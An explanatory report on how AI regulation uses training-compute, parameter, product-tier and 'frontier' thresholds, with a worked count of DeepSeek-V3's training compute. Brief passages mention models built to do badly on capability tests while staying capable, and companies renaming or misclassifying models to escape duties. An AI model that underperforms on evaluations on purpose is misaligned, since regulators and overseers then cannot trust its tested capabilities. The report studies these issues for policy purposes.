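# Measured and nominal thresholds for AI model size and compute in regulation and reporting

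## What a threshold compares, and how training compute is counted

A threshold in AI regulation is a rule that decides which AI models or companies are subject to particular legal duties. A developer may have to notify a government, test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and report accidents. Few lawmakers want to impose all of these duties on every student project and spam filter, so a law needs a test for who is covered. The most common test so far is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set it ten times higher, at 10^26.

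*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. Other areas of regulation use thresholds too. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra supervision from the Federal Reserve. Both thresholds spare smaller organisations a burden and let the regulator concentrate on fewer, larger ones.

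### Concern, proxy and procedure

The Federal Reserve worries that a bank's collapse could drag other banks down. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the law uses the bank's total assets, and accounting rules determine how to add them up. Any threshold has the same three parts: a concern, a proxy (something measured in place of the concern because the concern is hard to measure) and a procedure for calculating the number. For advanced AI, the concern is what a model can do and the harm that could follow. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model, and the procedure is a method for counting them.

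A threshold can go wrong in more than one way. The proxy may have little to do with the concern the threshold is meant to address. Or the proxy may be fine, but the counting procedure may be so loose that two honest engineers get different totals for the same training run. A better formula fixes only the second problem.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conclude that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk but the best available first filter. They describe a chain of correlations in which more compute goes with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The link from compute to loss is the best documented. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05,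 provided the developer uses the compute well. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and this pattern holds over many orders of magnitude. The link from loss to capability is less regular. Some abilities appear suddenly, and on some tasks larger models did worse before still larger ones did better. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

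A label or proxy can also drift, meaning that the gap between it and what it once stood for grows over time. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an example. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute and was a fair guide to capability. Developers have since come to rely much more on other methods, such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model).

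Procedures for applying a threshold differ in how far someone else could repeat them. A measured threshold uses a quantity that anyone with the records can recompute by a stated method, while a nominal threshold uses a name, a product tier or a declared figure that the regulator accepts without checking. Most real rules lie somewhere between the two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Such a figure is not much better than a label if it comes without its method and records. By contrast, the "70B" in a model's name is a label for 70 billion parameters, but anyone can count them if the developer has published the model for download.

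Even a well-measured proxy will sort some models wrongly. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches models that give no cause for concern, and under-inclusive when it misses models that do. Because risk varies continuously, every threshold makes some errors of both kinds, and moving it reduces one kind but increases the other. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that whether a system becomes a weapon depends on capability, intent and the setting of its use, so a single compute figure is bound to give both false positives and false negatives. Specialised scientific models are the standard example of a false negative. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, was told to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known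 chemical agents. A threshold meant for the largest language models would miss a small tool of that kind.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then refines the model for its intended use through shorter rounds of training.

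A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so its size can be given as its total parameter count or its active parameter count, the number used to process each token.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed. People mix up the two abbreviations because they look nearly the same, and because "compute" can also mean the chips themselves. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an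 Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

Running a finished model also takes operations, known as inference compute. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but all the answers a popular model gives over its lifetime may take more than its training did. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them base duties on training compute and none on inference compute.

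Training compute also differs from model size. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists compute estimates for several small open models, including 3.7 × 10^23 operations for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 1.6 × 10^23 for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion. The smaller model took more than twice the compute because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 9 trillion for the larger one. Rules based on parameters and on compute would therefore rank the two models in opposite orders.

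### Counting from the model's design

One way to estimate training compute needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires for each training token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, derives it from the two passes through the network. In the forward pass, the network multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which traces the error to its causes, takes about twice as many because it calculates how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. This adds four operations, for a total of six. Kaplan and colleagues used this count in 2020, and the European Commission (2025) cites them for it in its guidelines on the AI Act.

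For a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, somewhat under the European threshold. If the same model were trained on 24 trillion tokens, the estimate would be just above the threshold.

The formula is an approximation, and the main thing missing from it is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens in a text to one another. Its cost per token grows with the length of the text. From the expressions in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, attention adds a share equal to the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, where width is the count of numbers that represent each token inside the network. For a model 8,192 wide and texts of 8,192 tokens, that is about 8 per cent. With texts of 131,072 tokens, attention would cost more than everything else together. (The Commission's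 guidelines give the condition for ignoring attention with the number of parameters where Kaplan and colleagues have the width. In that form practically any language model satisfies it.)

So far this has mattered little, because developers do most of their training on shorter texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tests the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same main title.) The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts. The multiplier also varies with architecture, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the usual range at 5 to 8, with 6 as its baseline. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the active parameters, since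 the idle ones perform no operations.

### Counting from the hardware

The other way starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the figure on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed which a training run achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips sit idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or another calculation finishes. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), at a peak of 10^15 operations per second (about that of Nvidia's H100) and a utilisation of 40 per cent. The total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

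The number of chips and the number of days are easy to establish, but utilisation is harder. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites 40 to 70 per cent for frontier models. In the example, 20 per cent would give 1.6 × 10^25 and 60 per cent would give 4.7 × 10^25, about three times as much. Peak speed can also be misread. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using the wrong line of the data sheet roughly doubles or halves the answer.

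The two methods are also not fully independent. Engineers commonly state utilisation as the number of tokens processed per second, relative to the maximum the hardware could process for that architecture. Calculating that maximum requires the number of operations per token, which again depends on the factor of 6.

Experts disagree about which method a regulator should prefer. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts both and calls the formula more precise. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware count for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. They concede that the logs record how much computation the chips did but not its purpose, so the method fails if the law excludes certain kinds of work. Some legal definitions do exclude work, since neither formula specifies which stages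 of development belong in the total.

Erben and colleagues compare the two estimates for 23 models and find that they differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets developers use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. A factor of 1.4 would be outside that margin, although a developer with its own logs should do better than someone working from published details. Heim and Koessler think the fine points are not critical when training compute grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for most models, which are far from any threshold, but wrong for a model estimated at 9 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold.

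### What one may want of a test

Being countable is only part of what makes a quantity useful in a law. Heim and Koessler, and Bommasani and colleagues, each set out features to look for, and between them they suggest a list like this:

- it tracks risk, so that models above the line really are the more worrying ones
- the developer knows the result before training starts
- it is cheap to apply
- outsiders can check it
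- it is hard to game
- it is stable, so that the same line means much the same thing some years later

Some duties, such as taking care over training data, concern training itself, so a developer needs to know beforehand whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute when budgeting, whereas test results require a model to test and the number of users is known only after release. On outside checks, they cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope and was followed by widespread "null compliance".

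Parameter counts are easy to game. Heim and Koessler note that a mixture-of-experts design can change the count a great deal without making the model more capable, and that developers can prune parameters after training with little loss. A company could also manipulate scores on capability tests by building a model that does poorly on the test but well at the underlying task. Training compute is harder to game because, with a given method, a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model.

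The weak point of a compute threshold is that, if it stays fixed, it becomes both under-inclusive and over-inclusive over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later, far below a threshold still set at 10^25. Over the same years, the largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

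No known quantity has all six properties. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to the real concern than compute is, but they are slow and experts dispute how to run them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that cruder measures are often easier to administer and let companies predict whether a law will cover them. Most of these authors recommend compute as a simple first screen, with closer examination of whatever passes it. Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious. They advise against using compute alone, and say only that it may work best as a first filter if lawmakers use it at all. Screening by compute and then examining more closely handles over-inclusion well, because the examination can release a harmless model. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined unless the law has some other way of reaching it.

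## Product tiers and the word "frontier": labels with no fixed quantity behind them

A law could classify models by existing labels instead of measuring their size or compute. AI companies sort their products into tiers, and companies, legislators and journalists all talk about "frontier" models. A rule for "frontier models" or "each company's top tier" would be very easy to apply. Whether it would work depends on what the labels refer to and who can change them.

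### Tier names

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 in three tiers, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The announcement, reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), lists them "in ascending order of capability" and presents them as a way for customers to choose their own balance of intelligence, speed and cost. Anthropic did not disclose any of the models' parameter counts, but it published prices per million input tokens of $0.25 for Haiku, $3 for Sonnet and $15 for Opus. Larger models generally cost more to run, so Opus was probably the largest, but that is a guess from the price.

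Later announcements follow the same pattern. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 as a model for coding and long-running tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 as an upgrade to an earlier Sonnet. OpenAI and Google also sell their models in tiers, and *Claude 3 Family*, a web guide, lists GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini Pro and Flash, as examples. Google is a partial exception because it has disclosed some sizes. It presented the first Gemini models in December 2023 in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano, but gave parameter counts only for Nano (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion, for two versions meant to run on phones).

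The tier ranking holds, at best, within a single release. In June 2024, three months after Claude 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the company's test of whether models could fix bugs or add features in open-source code, the new middle-tier model solved 64 per cent of the problems, while Claude 3 Opus, the older top-tier model, solved 38 per cent. Sonnet cost a fifth as much. In 2025, Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet its "most intelligent model yet" in a list that still included Claude 3 Opus. In a later list, it described Sonnet 4.5 as having the "highest intelligence across most tasks" and Opus 4.1 as a model for specialised work.

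In 2026 Anthropic added a tier above Opus, called Mythos. Fortune (2026) describes it as "a significantly more powerful class of model", which again refers to ability, not size. When Anthropic put a Mythos-tier model on general sale in June, it charged $10 per million input tokens, double the price of Opus according to The Decoder. Opus must therefore have cost about $5 by then, down from $15 in 2024, so the new top tier was cheaper than the old one had been. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the price had fallen to $8 by November. A rule written in 2024 for "Opus models", meaning the strongest ones on sale, would have missed the strongest model by mid-2026, and so would a rule for models priced at $15 or more.

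The newest product names also don't correspond one-to-one with models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations, but both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to distil the model. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

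A person who uses Fable 5 sometimes gets an answer from Opus, and a register of models by product name would list one model twice, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A compute count would correctly show a single model, but it would not show a difference that matters a great deal for misuse. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, an area where the company rated Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world.

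Anthropic already has a rule that depends on a tier name. It stores all traffic from "Mythos-class" models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to detect attacks. The rule covers Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar or higher capability, and Anthropic decides which models those are. This nominal threshold probably works well enough because Anthropic wants the data and has no reason to put a model in the wrong class. If the tier name triggered a legal duty that the company wanted to avoid, it would have a reason to misclassify a model, and renaming a product is easy.

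### What "frontier" means

No single company controls the word "frontier". It moved from research into policy in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors. Later that month four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) collects the competing definitions and notes that the term describes a position rather than a technology.

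| Definition | A model is "frontier" if... | Does its status depend on other models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and co-authors, 2023 | it is highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months | Yes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | it matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes |
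| California and New York laws | its training took more than 10^26 operations | No |

Under a relative definition, a model can lose its frontier status even though its capabilities haven't changed. Suppose a company releases the best model in the world in January, and a rival releases a better one in May. Under the Forum's definition, the January model remains a frontier model until the rival's model has been in wide use for a year, which is 16 months after the January release.

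The Forum chose the 12-month delay because it wants a category broader than the current state of the art. Other parts of the definition are harder to apply. Only widely deployed models count towards the standard that others must beat, so Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of organisations in April 2026, would not count, however strong it was. The definition also refers to "a range of" benchmarks without naming them, so the status of a model that leads in coding but trails in biology depends on who picks the tests.

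Whether the movement is a fault depends on the concern behind the rule. A relative definition suits the concern that nobody yet understands what the newest models can do, because after a year of wide use people know a good deal about a model and scrutiny can shift to newer ones. But if the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon, a relative definition wrongly exempts older models, which remain just as useful to the weapon-builder after better ones come out.

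### A relative definition in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also uses a relative definition, though not the word "frontier". It puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) if they pose "systemic risk". The main test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 3(64), a model has them if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced" general-purpose models, going by the capabilities "recorded" in those models.

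Read literally, this definition always covers the strongest model, even if every model is harmless, because that model matches itself. How many other models it covers depends on the phrase "the most advanced" models, which is plural but gives no number. A model would have to match the third best if the phrase means the top three, but only the twentieth best if it means the top twenty. The word "recorded" suggests that someone has tested the leading models and written down the results, so a very strong model that a company keeps to itself might not raise the standard.

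A developer cannot apply this test alone, because it needs up-to-date results for its rivals' models on the same tasks. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations helps here, because the Act presumes that any model above it has high-impact capabilities. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, explains that the developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. In practice, the relative definition may matter mostly as grounds for this rebuttal. A company whose model passed the threshold in 2024 has a stronger case every year, even if the model doesn't change.

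### The "Super Intelligence" order

The US government changed its term for artificial intelligence in 2026 without changing what the term covers. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they previously would have written "Artificial Intelligence".

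The order defines SI as whatever "artificial intelligence" covers in an existing federal statute, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which seems to include ordinary spam filters. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that federal law covers the same technologies as before. The new name alone therefore did not change any AI company's legal duties.

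People soon used the term in different ways. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use SI only for a model that has reached, or is close to, superintelligence in the industry's sense. Usage is mixed even within the executive branch. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

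The scope may still change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. That period ended on 28 November. If Congress wrote a definition close to the industry's meaning into existing laws, those laws would cover very few systems, whereas the order's present definition would leave their coverage unchanged. Until that is settled, anyone who writes a rule about "SI" has to say which meaning they intend.

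### Risk levels that companies assign after testing

AI companies also publish risk scales that look like product tiers but are based on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, compares twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. To set a threshold, a company describes a way serious harm could happen, such as a novice making a known biological weapon, and the ability a model would need to make that possible. It then tests whether the model has that ability. If so, the company must apply stronger safeguards.

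OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to people with only basic training in making known threats. A model is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can do all the engineering for such a threat without human help. "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models also need them during development.

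A level of this kind applies to one model in one area of risk, whatever the product's name or price. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the reasoning version "High" in biology. Rijo writes that OpenAI also reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

Such levels are closer to a measurement than "Sonnet" or "Opus" is, but outsiders could not recompute most of them. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies. In other policies, the levels are defined by words like "meaningful" and "significantly", and the company that chose them judges whether its own model fits. All twelve policies also provide for later revision by the company.

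Testing takes time, so a company needs a rule for when to repeat it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, called for a new full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed one, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. The safeguards a model needed depended on the test results rather than on its compute. Heim and Koessler recommend much the same arrangement for regulators.

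### A government label with a secret test

The US government set up its own capability test with another executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

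The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The order also does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", though the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects that definition to come from the classified process. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that they might not learn the results of the NSA's assessments. It also quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the label itself "isn't voluntary at all".

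The White House finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions without a public answer.

The label "covered frontier model" is based on a real measurement, which may be a good one. There is also a plausible reason to keep the test secret, because a developer that knew it could train a model to do badly on it. But a developer that knows neither the method nor the threshold cannot work out whether its model is covered, and has to rely on the government's decision.

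### The case for labels, and a proposal to update the definition

Labels have the advantages that they need no measurement and the public can see them. A customer knows that a product is called Fable 5 but cannot tell how many operations went into training it. A relative label such as "frontier" also stays current without amendment, unlike a fixed number. The first notable model to exceed 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3, appeared in February 2025, and the Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 will have done so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

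These are good reasons to use labels for informing customers or for a company's own policy. They count for less when a label determines who has a legal duty. A company names its own product tiers, so it could avoid the duty by renaming a model. Renaming doesn't change whether a relative label applies, but that depends on other companies' models, which the company may know little about.

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly. CAISI would consult industry and base the definition on the capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address. The think tank argues that compute thresholds now treat equally capable models differently. Developers can use distillation, pruning or quantisation (storing parameters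 with less numerical precision) to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's ability at a fraction of its cost.

That argument is strong, but the think tank wants a definition based on dangerous capabilities and also wants the category to stay relatively small, and these aims may conflict. If 200 models are capable of serious harm in 2030, a capability-based definition ought to cover all 200. To keep the number down, CAISI would have to rank models against each other, and a dangerous model could then leave the category just because better ones had appeared.

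A company would also have trouble knowing its status in advance, because it can estimate compute before training but can't test capabilities until it has a model. CAISI might also change the definition during training. This uncertainty is tolerable for duties that begin at release, such as publishing test results, because the tests have to come first anyway. It is a bigger problem for duties that apply during training, such as protecting an unfinished model from theft.

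CAISI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its tests, announcing changes months ahead and applying those changes only to models whose training starts afterwards. But developers can game published tests more easily, and long notice periods would somewhat reduce the speed that is the main reason for updating the definition.

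## DeepSeek-V3: how one model gets several different sizes

A company can change a label by renaming a product, but it can't change a number that way. People still have to agree on what the number counts. DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published nearly everything needed to work out its size. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 and let anyone download its parameters. Depending on the calculation, its training took between 3.3 × 10^24 and 6.0 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the European threshold of 10^25.

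The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these figures:

- 671 billion parameters in total, with 37 billion active for any one token
- 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text
- 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips

The H800 is a variant of Nvidia's H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the H800 has slower links between chips to comply with regulations. The H800 does the arithmetic of training about as fast as an H100.

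### Why total and active parameters differ

V3 has 61 layers, and a token passes through all of them in turn. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, the feed-forward step is a single block of parameters that every token goes through. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and each of 58 layers replaces that block with 257 smaller ones, called experts.

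One of the 257 experts processes every token. A small component called a router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The remaining 248 experts don't process that token, though they may well be used for the next one.

The two parameter counts follow from this design. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the 257 experts in a layer have 11.3 billion. A token uses nine of those experts, or 0.4 billion parameters. Over 58 layers, the experts account for about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but a token uses only about 23 billion of these. It also uses the other 15 billion or so, which are mostly for attention, bringing the total to a little over 37 billion.

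The design appeals to developers because a model can have many more parameters without needing much more compute to train. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters. V3 therefore has nine times as many parameters as the Qwen model but uses over a third less training compute per token.

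### Working out the training compute

The short formula multiplies parameters by tokens and by 6. With V3's total parameters it gives

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25

and with its active parameters

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The active figure is the right one, because idle experts perform no operations.

DeepSeek trained all 671 billion parameters, but it trained each expert on only a small part of the text. Each token goes to eight of the 256 experts, so the average expert processed one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion. (DeepSeek keeps the load even by slightly lowering the score of any expert that gets too many tokens.) The calculation with total parameters wrongly assumes that every expert processed the whole text.

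This is more than a matter of convention, because the chips could not have performed 6.0 × 10^25 operations in 2.788 million chip-hours. Each chip would have had to average almost 6 × 10^15 operations per second, which is about six times the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers and three times its peak for 8-bit numbers.

Erben and colleagues also tell regulators to count only active parameters in this formula. The European Commission's guidelines are easier to misread because they define the parameter term as "the total number of model parameters". Their only warning is in the preceding sentence, which limits the formula to "some dense" large language models. A developer who missed the word "dense" would estimate V3's training compute at six times the threshold.

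The hardware method starts from the chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, they come to

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24

This assumes full speed all the time, so the active-parameter figure of 3.3 × 10^24 implies utilisation of about 33 per cent, which is well within the usual range for large training runs.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek measured a somewhat higher utilisation, 39 per cent, and two things account for the difference. First, they count 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the short formula, because they include attention. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Second, the 2.788 million hours include 124,000 hours of work after pre-training. Without those hours, running at full speed would give 9.5 × 10^24 operations, and 3.7 is 39 per cent of 9.5.

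Teaching the model to handle longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens at a time, took most of those 124,000 hours. This stage used less than 1 per cent as many tokens as pre-training but over 4 per cent of total chip-hours, largely because attention requires much more computation per token on long texts. Post-training took only 5,000 hours. DeepSeek's total excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the Commission's guidelines also let developers exclude exploratory research.

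Zhao and colleagues give a second utilisation figure for the same run, 44 per cent. A language model relates each token only to the ones before it, so efficient software skips half of the possible pairs of tokens. Some engineers count the skipped operations anyway, which gives the 44 per cent figure. Both conventions are common, so a regulator who asks for "utilisation" should specify whether to include the skipped operations.

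DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days on 2,048 chips, or about 2.67 million chip-hours. The technical report gives 2.664 million for pre-training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of 2.9 × 10^24 operations, using its own cost formulas. Reasonable estimates thus range from about 3 to 4 × 10^24, all well below the European threshold.

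### What the number format does to "peak speed"

A chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it computes with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because numbers with fewer bits take less circuitry and memory. Developers have mostly trained models in 16-bit formats. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in an 8-bit format called FP8, but kept higher precision for sensitive parts such as attention. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit version's loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

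The data sheet makes the right peak even harder to find. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion in FP8, both marked with an asterisk. The asterisk means "with sparsity", according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page. The chip reaches these speeds only if half of the parameters are zero in a regular pattern, which allows it to skip them. Ordinary training doesn't use this feature, so the relevant peaks are half as high, at 989 trillion in 16-bit formats and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

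The figure of 1,979 trillion is therefore either the wrong peak for 16-bit training or the right one for 8-bit training. Multiplying V3's chip-hours by a peak of 989 trillion operations per second gives an upper limit of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. The upper limit is 2.0 × 10^25 with a peak of 1,979 trillion and 4.0 × 10^25 with 3,958 trillion. V3's chip-hours alone aren't enough to show that its training compute was below the threshold, since chips running at full 8-bit speed would have exceeded it.

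None of this matters if the utilisation is a percentage of the same peak. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second on each chip, which is 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 19 per cent of the 8-bit peak, and either pair of numbers gives the same total. But someone who combined the 8-bit peak with the 39 per cent would get twice the true figure. Someone who took the starred FP8 speed and assumed a typical utilisation of 40 per cent would get 1.6 × 10^25, and would wrongly conclude that V3 was over the threshold. A rule could avoid the problem by requiring the speed the chips achieved, in operations per second, instead of a percentage.

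| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × total parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 | above |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | below |
| 250 billion operations per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 | below |
| Chip-hours at full 16-bit speed | 9.9 × 10^24 | just below |
| Chip-hours at full 8-bit speed | 2.0 × 10^25 | above |
| Chip-hours at the measured speed | 3.9 × 10^24 | below |

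The last row is probably the most accurate, because it covers all the stages and includes attention. The short formula with active parameters gives a figure about 15 per cent lower, well within the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit operation counts for as much as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues give some support for this, writing that a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations. But engineers don't always count this way. When DeepSeek compares how much compute its newer models need to run, it converts operations into "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", so a figure from an engineering paper may need converting back before it goes into a regulatory filing.

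### Parameter counts in names and files

DeepSeek-V3 has either 671 billion or 685 billion parameters, depending on whether the count includes a module that learned to predict one token further ahead during training. DeepSeek notes that the version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has 685 billion, which includes the module's 14 billion. Users can discard the module, and the model works normally without it.

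The active count also depends on what is included. In its notes on the weight files, DeepSeek puts it at 36.7 billion, including 0.9 billion for a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. For each token, the model only looks up one row of this table and does hardly any arithmetic with it, so an engineer estimating compute might reasonably leave it out. These differences are 2 or 3 per cent, and would matter only for a model very close to a threshold.

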